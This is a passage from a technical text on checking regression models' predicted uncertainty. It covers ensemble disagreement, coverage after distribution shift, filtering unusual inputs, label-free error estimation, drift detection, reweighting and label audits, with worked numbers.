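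Errors that are too large in some directions and too small in others can cancel out in a single total. Graziani and Ngom therefore rotate the errors into uncorrelated combinations and divide each by its stated standard deviation. A correct model would give 80 independent values from a standard Gaussian, which the evaluator can check with the quantile test. Their example had too many extreme values.

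The same researchers encountered the problem in practice with an algorithm that searches for manufacturing settings. The algorithm needed 136 rounds because its Gaussian process had the wrong covariances, but it needed only 18 when they let it add terms to the covariance function after repeated implausible distances.

In the joint score, independent gauge errors add τ² only to the diagonal of K, whereas an uncertain offset shared by all readings adds its variance to every entry. Joint scoring also produces fewer scores, one per group. Sivula and colleagues expect the reliability of the standard error to depend on the number of groups rather than the number of measurements.

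## What predicted uncertainty can show when there are no labels

Every check so far has compared predictions with measurements, but once a model is in use, there may be no measurements. A doctor may not learn a patient's true value for months, and nobody can yet measure next week's weather. In such cases, we have only the model's predicted means, its σs and, for an ensemble, the differences between its members' predictions.

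None of these measures can show on its own that the predictions are right. Suppose three networks predict that a part is 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 mm long. Their standard deviation is 0.082 mm, so the relative ensemble disagreement is 0.8%. If the part measures 10 mm, the ensemble's mean is exactly right. If it measures 14 mm, the error is 4 mm, or 49 times the standard deviation. The disagreement is 0.8% in both cases because it is calculated from the predictions alone.

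The same is true of every statistic that uses only predictions, including sharpness, the relative predictive spread and c_v, and of any test built from them. Suppose two factories send a model identical inputs. The lengths of parts from the first follow the predictive distributions exactly, while every part from the second is 4 mm longer. The model makes the same predictions for both, so a test without labels must give the same result for both. If it raises a false alarm for 5% of batches from the first factory, it also raises an alarm for only 5% of batches from the second, where the predictions are badly biased.

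If we assume that new parts come from the same distribution as an earlier labelled test set, the calibration measured on that set still applies to them. The evidence for calibration is then the old labels and this assumption, which the predictions cannot confirm.

### Disagreement and error in an ensemble

For an ensemble, a short derivation shows which part of the error is missing. Each member's error has two parts, its distance from the ensemble mean μ̄ and the error of that mean:

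μₘ − y = (μₘ − μ̄) + (μ̄ − y)

Square both sides and average over the M members. The cross term is 2(μ̄ − y) times the average of μₘ − μ̄, which is zero. Rearranging gives

(μ̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (μₘ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The squared error of the ensemble mean therefore equals the members' average squared error minus their variance. Without y, only the variance can be calculated. For the three networks it is 0.0067 mm². If the part measures 10 mm, the members' average squared error is also 0.0067 mm², so the squared error of the ensemble mean is zero. If the part measures 14 mm, the members' average squared error is 16.0067 mm², and the squared error of the ensemble mean is 16 mm².

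The minus sign means that, for members of a given accuracy, more disagreement makes the ensemble more accurate, because more of their errors cancel out. People usually take disagreement as a sign of error, and it can still be a useful warning, since each member is often less accurate on the inputs where members disagree. But this is an empirical pattern, and checking whether a particular model follows it requires labels.

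Even without labels, the identity guarantees that the members' average squared error is at least as large as the variance of their predictions, because the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative. If two networks predict 16 and 24 mm, at least one of them is wrong by 4 mm or more, whatever the part measures. High disagreement therefore proves that at least one member is inaccurate, although the average prediction may be right. Low disagreement puts no upper limit on the error of either the members or the ensemble.

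### Errors that the members share

How badly disagreement understates the error depends on how much of the error the members have in common. Suppose their errors average zero, each has variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ. The expected values are

squared error of the ensemble mean = v [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

variance among the members = v (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/M)

With five members, v = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the squared error is 0.92 and the variance is 0.08. The ensemble's RMSE is 0.96, but the standard deviation of its members is only 0.28, or 0.32 when dividing by M − 1 instead of M. The table shows the results for other correlations.

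| Correlation between members' errors | RMSE of the ensemble mean | Spread of the members | RMSE / spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 11 |

For five members, the spread matches the RMSE only if the correlation ρ is 0.375. The correlation cannot be inferred from the predictions, because the spread depends on both v and ρ. Five members with independent errors and v = 0.1 also have a spread of 0.28, but their ensemble's RMSE is 0.14 instead of 0.96.

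Adding members does not solve the problem. With a thousand members and ρ = 0.9, the RMSE is still 0.95 and the spread is 0.32. A constant bias shared by all members would be worse, because it adds to the error without changing the spread.

Ensemble members share errors because they usually have the same training data, inputs and network design. If tool wear affects the length of a part and nobody recorded the wear, every network will miss its effect. According to *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, the main difficulty with ensembles of neural networks is keeping the members' fitted functions different. Different starting weights and shuffled training data are sometimes enough. One remedy pulls each member's weights toward their own random draw from a prior distribution. Another uses a prior over functions, because two networks with very different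 weights can compute the same function. Both can make the members more diverse, but neither measures how much error they still share.

### Coverage after a distribution shift

Shared errors matter most when new data differ from the training data. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) measured the effect on twelve sets of small images. Each task was to predict one number, such as the number of cells in a microscope picture. Two sets had no distribution shift, and the other ten had shifts ranging from slight to severe.

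They compared ten methods. Before testing, they adjusted each method's 90% intervals to cover exactly 90% of a validation set that resembled the training data. The table shows coverage on the test images for the five methods that gave an interval for every image. "Gaussian ensemble" means five networks that each predict a mean and a variance.

| Task | Test images compared with training images | Conformal prediction | Gaussian ensemble | Range over five methods |
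|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count | Same distribution | 91% | 90% | 90–91% |
| Cell count | Also include counts below and above the training range | 55% | 59% | 50–59% |
| Cell count | Also include counts in a gap in the training range | 64% | 71% | 64–71% |
| Chair angle | Same distribution | 91% | 91% | 90–91% |
| Chair angle | Also include angles below and above the training range | 62% | 62% | 61–66% |
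| Chair angle | Also include angles in a gap in the training range | 66% | 73% | 66–75% |
| Wealth of an area | Other African countries | 87% | 87% | 82–87% |
| Heart chamber volume | Filled instead of contracted | 60% | 80% | 60–80% |
| Brain tumour area | Other scans from the same collection | 89% | 87% | 87–89% |
| Skin lesion area | Australia instead of Austria | 71% | 82% | 71–82% |
| Area of cell nuclei | Another institution | 84% | 55% | 55–84% |
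| Area of buildings | Rural Austria instead of US cities | 64% | 81% | 64–81% |

All five methods had close to 90% coverage when nothing had changed, but none reached 90% on any of the other ten data sets. Coverage fell each time the researchers widened the range of test values. The Gaussian ensemble often did better than conformal prediction, but it did worst of all on the cell nuclei, so the results don't support a general rule about which method to trust.

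An average over the test set can also hide how bad the intervals are for unfamiliar cases. The chair networks trained on angles between 15 and 75 degrees, and the test angles ran from 0 to 90, so about two thirds of the test angles were familiar. If coverage for the familiar angles stayed at 90%, they account for 60 of the 62 percentage points of overall coverage, and the intervals contained the true angle for only about 5% of the unfamiliar chairs.

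The way conformal prediction guarantees coverage explains why it failed here. Suppose 99 validation errors and one new error are exchangeable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the 100, so an interval that extends to the 90th smallest validation error on each side of the prediction will contain the new measurement at least 90% of the time.

In the heart data, the validation errors came from images of contracted hearts and the new errors from images of hearts full of blood. Errors above the validation set's 90% limit became much more common, so the ranks were no longer equally likely. This does not contradict the theorem, because its condition did not hold. The interval widths could not reveal the shift, because this method uses the same width for every image.

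The exact percentages come from a single network design and 64 × 64 pixel images, so they may not apply to newer or larger models. But the underlying problem also appeared in the 2026 simulations by Wizgall and colleagues, where epistemic estimates tended to miss the part of the error that comes from bias.

In the 2025 turbulence study, researchers trained models to reproduce a known set of turbulence equations, then tested them on inputs outside the training range. An exact Gaussian process was the most accurate, with a neural-network ensemble close behind. The ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood in both out-of-range tests, but it tied with variational inference for the lowest miscalibration error in only one. The researchers could rank the methods only because they had the correct outputs for the test inputs.

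### Filtering out unusual inputs

A model can also reject an input that looks unfamiliar instead of making a prediction. The other five methods that Gustafsson and colleagues tested did this by scoring each image and rejecting any that scored above a threshold. The researchers set each method's threshold to reject 5% of the validation images.

Some filters scored each image by the predicted variance or the disagreement between ensemble members. Others used the network's features, the internal numbers from which it calculates its prediction. These filters estimated how common an image's combination of features was among the training images and rejected images with rare combinations.

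A network's predicted variance can stay low for images whose features are clearly unusual, as it did in the cell-counting data with a gap in the training counts. The training images contained either up to 50 cells or more than 150, so about half of the test images had counts that were absent from training. A filter based on the network's own variance rejected only 2.5% of the images, and coverage on the rest was 65%. A filter based on the density of the features rejected 51%, and coverage on the rest rose to 89%.

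Filtering by disagreement between the members of the Gaussian ensemble worked poorly on the same data. It rejected 9% of the images and lowered coverage from 71% to 68%. Coverage probably fell because the rejected images had the widest intervals, which often contained the true count.

The feature filter worked almost perfectly on all the synthetic data sets but helped little on the real ones. For the hearts, it rejected 29% of the images but raised a single Gaussian network's coverage only from 73% to 75%. For the nuclei, it rejected 9%, and coverage rose from 59% to 60%. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better model of which inputs are normal, but they don't establish the cause. The network can also predict the label of an unusual image well, and a familiar-looking image can relate to its label in an unfamiliar way.

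Even without labels, the share of inputs that a filter rejects provides some evidence of whether the inputs have changed. If a filter should reject 5% of familiar inputs and it rejects 90 out of 1,000 independent new ones, the excess is nearly six standard deviations, so the inputs have almost certainly changed. But that share is a poor guide to the size of the prediction errors. The filter for the nuclei rejected 9% of images when coverage was below 60%, while the filter for the wealth data rejected 6% when coverage was about 85%. An excess of rejections is a reason to collect labels, but the predictions may be poor even without one.

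### Does a larger σ go with a larger error?

For a Gaussian process, σ mainly measures how unusual an input is. With a fixed similarity function k, the variance of the unknown function at a new input x* is

σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k*

Here K contains the similarities between the known inputs, k* contains their similarities to the new input, and τ² is the variance of the noise. The measurements do not appear in the formula, so they can affect σ only through the choice of k and τ². If the new input is unlike all the known ones, the values in k* are small, so little is subtracted and σ remains large. The formula does not use the error of the mean at x*.

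In *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels*, Miñoza, Laylo and Ibañez (2026) applied this idea to four existing AI weather models that give a single forecast without uncertainty. They calculated the similarities from the features in each model's last layer. The forecasts started on 100 dates in 2021, each three days before a recorded flood, storm or other disaster, and covered 17 weather variables from 6 hours to 5 days ahead.

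In this study, the coefficient of variation is the uncertainty dispersion c_v, calculated from the σs of different forecasts. One version of the method splits the features into statistically independent components, and its c_v reached 1.81. Another version keeps the directions in which the features vary most, and its c_v ranged from 0.01 to 0.49. Split conformal prediction used one width for each variable and lead time, so its c_v was zero.

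Miñoza and colleagues point out that a c_v above zero is necessary for telling hard forecasts from easy ones, but not sufficient.

The researchers therefore calculated the rank correlation between σ and the absolute error, using ERA5 as the truth. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Larger σs tended to go with larger errors, but the correlation was weak. It was between 0.25 and 0.33 across lead times for AIFS, the model of the European weather centre ECMWF, and lower but still positive for the other three models.

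The study treats a correlation above 0.3 as adequate, but the best achievable value depends on c_v. With Gaussian errors and log-normally distributed σs, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected rank correlation of about 0.3 if c_v were 0.3 and about 0.63 if c_v were 1.

Setting the scale of σ also required labels. Before adjustment, the 90% intervals typically covered far fewer than 90% of cases, and the paper gives 50% as an example. If the errors were Gaussian, 50% coverage would mean the σs were too small by a factor of about 2.4. Multiplying them by factors fitted to known errors brought coverage for air temperature to between 89% and 91% for all four models. c_v could not have shown that the σs were too small, because it does not change when every σ is multiplied by the same factor.

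The coverage of the adjusted intervals is uncertain because there are only 100 dates, all from one year. The researchers calculate that if 90% of 100 independent cases fall inside the intervals, the true coverage is above 78% with 95% confidence. Weather on nearby dates is related, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### Choosing where to run new simulations

A more modest use of disagreement is to decide where new data would help most. For example, Harispe and colleagues studied a device in which one liquid enters another through a thin tube and breaks into droplets. A detailed simulation of the flow can take several hours, so they trained neural networks to predict the result in seconds. They had only 96 simulations of dripping, the operating mode in which the droplet diameter is defined.

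They used the networks to choose new simulations as follows:

1. Generate a large number of possible settings by interpolating between known ones, and keep those at which at least 18 of 20 other networks predict dripping.
2. Predict the droplet diameter at each setting with an ensemble of 20 networks, and calculate the relative disagreement.
3. Select settings from those with a disagreement above 20%, giving the highest values the best chance of selection.
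4. Simulate new settings interpolated between the selected ones and their neighbours, add the results to the training data, and retrain the networks.

Disagreement was below 10% at most settings but reached 70% at the highest. The high values clustered near the boundaries between dripping and the modes in which the liquid forms a jet, where small changes in the settings have large effects. About 200 simulations in these regions produced around 140 new dripping cases. Most of the rest produced jets, although the networks had predicted dripping. The researchers also simulated more jets to keep the training data balanced.

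After retraining, the number of settings with a disagreement above 20% fell from 9,526 to 15 on a new set of interpolated settings. The networks' predicted diameters were closer together, but they could still have been wrong. Harispe and colleagues therefore ran 171 further simulations, not used in training, and compared the results with the predictions.

| Error in predicted diameter | Before new data | After new data |
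|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.98% | 2.71% |
| Cases with an error of at most 3% | 47 | 91 |
| Cases with an error above 10% | 38 | 11 |

Predictions improved for 115 settings and got worse for 56. Most of these settings came from the regions that the new simulations targeted, so the tests show a gain in accuracy mainly in those regions.

The results do not show how much of the gain came from choosing settings by disagreement. The number of dripping cases for training more than doubled, which would probably have helped even if the researchers had chosen the settings at random. They did not run simulations at random settings for comparison. They also chose settings partly from existing knowledge of where the flow changes mode.

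A later step shows the risk of relying on agreement between networks. An optimisation algorithm searched for settings that would produce droplets of a given size. It penalised disagreement, so it favoured settings where the networks agreed, whether or not they were right. Simulations of 30 of the settings it found gave a median error of 2.7%, but in 22 of them the droplet was larger than predicted. If errors in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time.

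The worst design had a predicted diameter of 189.8 µm and a simulated diameter of 227.5 µm, an error of 16.6%. The disagreement was only 3.1%, or about 6 µm, so the error was more than six times as large. A user who accepted any prediction with a disagreement below 20% would have accepted this one. Harispe and colleagues warn about this danger of shared bias and suggest correcting the bias with a few validation simulations, which would serve as labels.

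### Which uses need labels

It is legitimate to use disagreement or σ to choose what to measure, because the new measurement can correct a bad choice. If the ensemble members disagree about a part but their average is right, the result is one unnecessary measurement. Using low disagreement as a reason not to measure is riskier, because an error the members share will go unnoticed.

For that reason, some measurements should go to cases chosen at random, including cases on which the members agree. If the members share a large error on 10% of inputs, 30 random measurements have a 96% chance of including at least one of those inputs. A search guided only by disagreement might never reach them. Random measurements can also be used to estimate the average error over all cases. Measurements chosen for high disagreement would give a biased estimate, often too pessimistic.

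Flagging unusual inputs without labels is also legitimate, as long as the flag is taken only as a description of the input. A flagged image can go to a specialist, and a flagged reading can prompt an engineer to check the sensor. Labels are needed to find out whether flagged cases have larger errors and whether the remaining predictions are accurate enough to use.

Predictions alone can reveal a few failures. If ensemble members make widely different predictions, at least one of them is wrong, and a σ that is the same for every case cannot help to rank them. For the weather models, Miñoza and colleagues also recommend checking how much of the initial variance the Gaussian process formula subtracts. In one test it subtracted 92%, and the remaining σs could no longer be used to tell difficult forecasts from routine ones. They suggest keeping the share below 90%, which makes σ more likely to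 be informative but does not show that it is the right size.

Any claim about the size of the errors needs labels, or assumptions that connect the new cases to labelled ones. This applies to coverage, the mean z², ENCE, the log-likelihood and the factor used to rescale σ. It also applies to the claim that a new version of a model is better than the old one. If retraining an ensemble halves the disagreement between its members, its accuracy may have improved, worsened or stayed the same.

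## Estimating error from few labels or none

Several methods estimate a model's error on new cases with very few labels or none. Each replaces the missing labels with an assumption, for example that several sources make unrelated errors, or that the relation between inputs and outputs has not changed. The new predictions usually cannot show whether the assumption holds.

### Three sources with unrelated errors

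Suppose three sources, a, b and c, each give the lengths of the same parts, and their errors are uncorrelated. The true length cancels out of the difference between any two sources, so Var(a − b) is the sum of their error variances. Combining the three differences gives

error variance of a = ½ [Var(a − b) + Var(a − c) − Var(b − c)]

If no source has a constant offset, this is the average of (a − b)(a − c). When a is too high, it is too high relative to both b and c, so the product tends to be positive. The errors of b and c each affect only one factor and average out.

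Rieckh and Anthes (2018), in *Evaluating two methods of estimating error variances using simulated data sets*, trace this "three-cornered hat" method to Gray and Allan, who devised it in 1974 for atomic clocks. They also give the exact formula for correlated errors, in which the estimate for a equals

true error variance of a − Cov(a, b) − Cov(a, c) + Cov(b, c)

where each covariance is between the two sources' errors. If a and b share an error, their estimates are too small and the estimate for c is too large.

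For example, suppose a and b are neural networks whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 mm, and c is a gauge with an error of 0.5 mm. The last three columns give the estimated standard deviations of the errors in millimetres.

| Networks' errors | Var(a − b) | Var(a − c) | Var(b − c) | Network a | Network b | Gauge c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
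| Correlation 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.02 |

In the second row, the gauge appears to be the least accurate of the three sources, although it is the most accurate. An evaluator who rescaled the networks' σs to match the estimated errors would make them less than half the right size. The evaluator could not detect this mistake from the three variances, because sources with unrelated errors of 0.45, 0.45 and 1.02 mm would produce the same variances.

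Rieckh and Anthes tested the method on 1,460 simulated humidity profiles with known errors. When two sources' errors had a correlation of 0.2, the estimated standard deviations were 9% and 12% too small for those sources and 8% too large for the third. At a correlation of about 0.45, they were 18% and 37% too small and about 15% too large. Above about 0.7, one of the estimated variances became negative. A negative variance shows that the estimate is wrong, but it can also arise by chance in a small sample. *The three-cornered hat method for estimating error variances* lists outliers as another factor that limits accuracy.

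The method is suited to comparing a model with two instruments that work on different principles. Even then, a model trained on one instrument's readings may have learned that instrument's systematic errors. Comparing three models is a worse choice, because unrecorded influences such as tool wear make their errors correlated even if the models were trained independently.

### Ranking models without labels

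Dror, Nadler and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Regression*, allow for this unavoidable error. They compare each model, or "expert", with g(x), the best possible prediction from the inputs. They assume that the experts' deviations from g are uncorrelated with one another, and that the mean and variance of the true values are known from past experience or physical principles.

Knowing the true mean lets us find each model's average bias, even if all the models share it. For example, if a factory's parts are on average 4 mm longer than every model predicts, the factory can detect the gap by calculating the average length from the total length of a stack. But if the mean comes from old parts and the length has since changed, correct predictions would look biased.

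After removing these biases, let V be the variance of g across cases, and let aᵢ be the covariance between g and expert i's deviation from it. Then

Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ) = V + aᵢ + aⱼ

The left side needs only predictions. With three experts there are three pairs, and therefore three equations for a₁, a₂ and a₃ if V is known. Each expert's mean squared error follows:

MSEᵢ = Var(y) + Var(fᵢ) − 2(V + aᵢ)

But V is unknown, and any value between zero and Var(y) fits the covariances equally well. Suppose the lengths have a variance of 64 mm² and V is 60 mm², so even the best prediction has a mean squared error of 4 mm². Three experts add deviations with variances of 1, 4 and 9 mm², unrelated to g. The table shows the experts' estimated mean squared errors for three assumed values of V.

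| Assumed V (mm²) | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| 60 (correct) | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 64 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The ranking and the gaps between experts are right in every row, but the overall size of the errors depends entirely on V. The last row assumes that the inputs determine the length exactly, and it gives the same answer as the three-source method.

Dror and colleagues choose V by comparing the experts' estimated covariances with y against the main pattern of variation that the experts share. They justify this method for experts that are all close to g. It would not determine V in the example, because the three estimated covariances are equal to one another for every V.

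They tested the approach on 18 prediction tasks, with ten regression algorithms per task and 20 random splits of the data. It distinguished easy tasks from hard ones and generally identified the most and least accurate experts. They also used it to weight the experts in a combined prediction. In a competition to predict the concentrations of four proteins, with 12 models and about 2,500 cases, this combination was more accurate than the mean and median of the experts' predictions for three of the proteins.

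These results support using the method to discard poor models. They support its error estimates less strongly, because models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. If the three experts in the example also shared a deviation that was unrelated to g and had a variance of 3 mm², the method would underestimate each expert's error by 3 mm², even with the correct V.

### Detecting drift from differences between models

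In *Detecting virtual concept drift of regressors without ground truth values*, Oikarinen, Tiittanen and colleagues (2021) address the narrower question of whether a model's error has become unacceptably large. They assume that models trained on different parts of the data will disagree where the main model is unreliable.

For linear regression, they prove a version of this. Let f and f′ be models fitted to independent samples of sizes n and n′ from the same linear relation, with noise variance τ². For large samples,

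E[(f − y)²] = E[(f − f′)²] / (1 + n/n′) + τ²

When two models are trained on samples of equal size, the expected squared error of either is half the mean squared difference between their predictions, plus the noise variance. If the squared difference averages 0.5 mm² and the noise variance is 1 mm², the mean squared error is 1.25 mm². The difference can be calculated without labels, but estimating the noise variance requires them. If the noise variance in new data rose to 4 mm², the mean squared error would rise to 4.25 mm², while the difference between the models would stay the same.

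Their algorithm, called drifter, applies the idea to any regression model:

1. Divide the training data into overlapping periods of time, and fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to each.
2. For a new batch of 15 cases, calculate the root mean square difference between the main model's predictions and those of each simple model.
3. Take the second smallest difference as the indicator. If the batch resembles some period in the training data, at least two overlapping models should be close to the main one.
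4. Raise an alarm if the indicator is well above its usual value on the training data, for example by five standard deviations.

Linear models worked best in the second step. The support vector machines and random forests in the study predict nearly constant values far from their training data, whereas linear models keep diverging there, which gives a clearer warning.

The researchers trained on the first half of each data set and tested on the second. They counted a batch as drift if the main model's RMSE was more than twice its cross-validated RMSE on the training data. The table shows the best setting for each data set, with a linear main model for the simulated data.

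| Data | Batches with drift | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide in air | 85 | 63 | 22 of 159 |
| Flight delays | 16 | 11 | 1 of 1,251 |
| Simulated data | 11 | 9 | 1 of 55 |
| Bicycle rentals | 18 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Bicycle rentals, trend removed | 0 | – | 0 of 23 |

The air-quality model was trained on data from March to August and applied to data from September to February, when conditions were new. The method can detect this kind of change. These detection rates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test labels to choose the thresholds.

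The bicycle model failed for a different reason, a change in the relation between its inputs and rentals. Rentals rose in the second year, probably because the service had become more popular, but the weather and calendar inputs did not reflect this. No method that uses only those inputs could have detected the change. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest adding inputs that might capture it. The method raised no false alarms after the researchers removed the trend, but this is not evidence that it works, since they had set the threshold above every value of the indicator.

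The 2019 preprint was titled *Estimating regression errors without ground truth values*. The later title is more accurate because the detection rates describe alarms, not how closely the indicator matches the size of the error.

### Reweighting old labels

If only the mix of inputs has changed, old labelled cases can still provide an estimate of the new error. Each old case gets a weight equal to the ratio of how common its input is in the new and old data:

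w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The estimated mean z² for the new data is then Σ wᵢzᵢ² / Σ wᵢ. Suppose 80% of the old parts were short, with a mean z² of 1, and 20% were long, with a mean z² of 2.5, giving an overall mean of 1.3. If 20% of the new parts are short and 80% are long, short parts get a weight of 0.25 and long parts a weight of 4, and the estimate rises to 2.2.

Large weights make the estimate less precise. For weights unrelated to the spread of the scores, a common approximation is

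effective n = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With 100 old labels, this is 100²/325, or about 31.

With many inputs, the usual way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones. If π(x) is the probability that a case with input x is old, its weight is proportional to (1 − π(x))/π(x). Zou, Witten and Williamson use these weights in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) and state the two main conditions for them to work.

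One condition for reweighting is that the relation between input and output is the same in both sets. If the tool that makes long parts has worn down and their mean z² is now 4, the true value for the new data is 3.4. The reweighted estimate is still 2.2, because the inputs and old labels have not changed. Reweighting would have missed the rise in bicycle rentals for the same reason.

The other condition is overlap, which means every kind of new input must have had some chance of appearing among the old labeled cases. If a fifth of the new parts are longer than any old one, no old case can represent them, whatever its weight. Weak overlap is also a problem. If a kind of part made up 1% of the old data and makes up half of the new data, its weight is 50, and half of the result depends on one or two labels out of 100.

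### How many labels an audit needs

An audit, in which someone measures a small sample of the new cases, doesn't depend on either condition. As in a single ENCE bin, if σ is right and the errors are Gaussian, the mean z² over n independent labels has a standard error of √(2/n), or 0.2 with 50 labels. The table gives the range that contains a calibrated model's mean z² 95% of the time, and the chance that an overconfident model's mean z² is above that range.

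| Labels | Standard error | 95% range | Chance of detecting σ 10% too small | Chance of detecting σ 20% too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.48–1.71 | 12% | 35% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.65–1.43 | 21% | 65% |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.81–1.21 | 58% | 99% |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.90–1.10 | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Fifty labels are enough to detect a serious failure. For example, if every σ is half the right size, the mean z² will be about 4, and the audit will almost certainly detect the problem. But a mean z² of 1.1 from 50 labels is not good evidence that σ is accurate to within 10%.

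Heavy-tailed errors require more labels. If they follow a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the variance of z² is 5 instead of 2. The standard error with 50 labels is then 0.32, and matching the Gaussian precision takes 125 labels.

### Which cases to label

The earlier warning against measuring only the uncertain cases also applies to audits. Suppose a model makes one prediction for each of 1,000 parts, with σ = 3 mm for 100 of them and σ = 0.5 mm for the other 900. The σs are right except for 90 of the confident predictions, which are off by 4 mm. An audit of 50 parts with σ = 3 mm would find a mean z² of about 1, although the mean over all 1,000 parts is 6.7.

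Random sampling avoids this problem, but it is not the only valid choice. The evaluator could label 25 parts from each group and weight the group averages by the groups' real shares:

mean z² = 0.9 × (average for σ = 0.5 mm) + 0.1 × (average for σ = 3 mm)

This gives the right answer on average, whereas the plain average of the 50 labels would typically be about 4.2. More generally, each labelled case gets a weight of one over its probability of selection. Labelling only the cases with large σs gives the confident ones a selection probability of zero, which no weighting can correct.

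The labelling probabilities are hardest to establish when nobody has planned the sample. Zou and colleagues give the example of patients in wealthy areas, who may be more likely to have a recorded diagnosis because they can attend appointments more easily. An evaluator can estimate the probabilities from the inputs, but the error estimate is biased if something unrecorded affects both the labelling and the error.

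### Adding predictions to a small audit

Prediction-powered inference combines a few labels with many unlabelled cases. It needs a cheap substitute for the quantity of interest that is available for every case. To estimate a model's mean squared error, the substitute could be σ²:

estimate = labelled mean of (y − μ)² + λ × (overall mean of σ² − labelled mean of σ²)

Suppose 50 randomly chosen parts have a mean squared error of 1.40 mm² and an average σ² of 1.30 mm², while the average σ² over 10,000 parts is 1.10 mm². The sampled parts were apparently harder to predict than usual. With λ = 1, subtracting the 0.20 mm² difference in average σ² lowers the error estimate to 1.20 mm². If λ is fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the σs are poor, because random sampling makes the expected correction zero.

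A good choice of λ multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the substitute and the real quantity. However, *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that estimating λ from few labels can add more variance than the method removes. For Gaussian data and unlimited unlabelled cases, the method improves on using the n labels alone only if ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 labels. Using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate the error also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Splitting the labels in half avoids this but raises the threshold to 0.21.

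Using σ² helps only modestly, even when σ is perfect. For calibrated Gaussian errors and log-normally distributed σs, the correlation between σ² and the squared error is 0.43 when c_v is 0.4, so 50 labels give as precise an estimate as about 61 would without σ². When c_v is 0.1, the correlation is 0.14 and there is practically no gain. The correlation can never exceed 0.58, at which 50 labels would be equivalent to 75.

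For unlabelled cases, a more accurate model's predictions could be a better substitute for y. The tested model's own prediction μ cannot be used, because every squared error would then be zero.

*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) ranks seven regression models of protein fitness in this way, using another protein model to supply the missing labels. It ranks them by the correlation between their predictions and experimental measurements, which does not test σ.

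More recent regression studies mostly estimate properties of the outcome instead of a model's error. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calculates how many labels a study needs, with an example planned around a difference of 4 mmHg in blood pressure. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) estimates averages and fits linear regressions.

Some of the most relevant evaluation methods have been tested only on classification. Zou and colleagues' theory also covers averages such as the mean squared error, but their experiments only estimate performance measures for binary classifiers. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 to 100 labels with 1,000 unlabelled cases and the scores of several classifiers. Its estimates of performance, including calibration error, had about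 a fifth of the error of estimates from the labels alone. The method fits a separate distribution of scores for each class, so it does not directly apply to a continuous measurement.

Zou and colleagues prove that unlabelled cases can reduce the variance of an estimate only to the extent that the inputs predict the quantity being averaged. For the mean z², if a model is calibrated at every input, the expected z² is 1 for every case, so the inputs do not help predict it. Adding predictions for unlabelled cases therefore cannot reduce the number of labels needed to confirm that such a model is calibrated.
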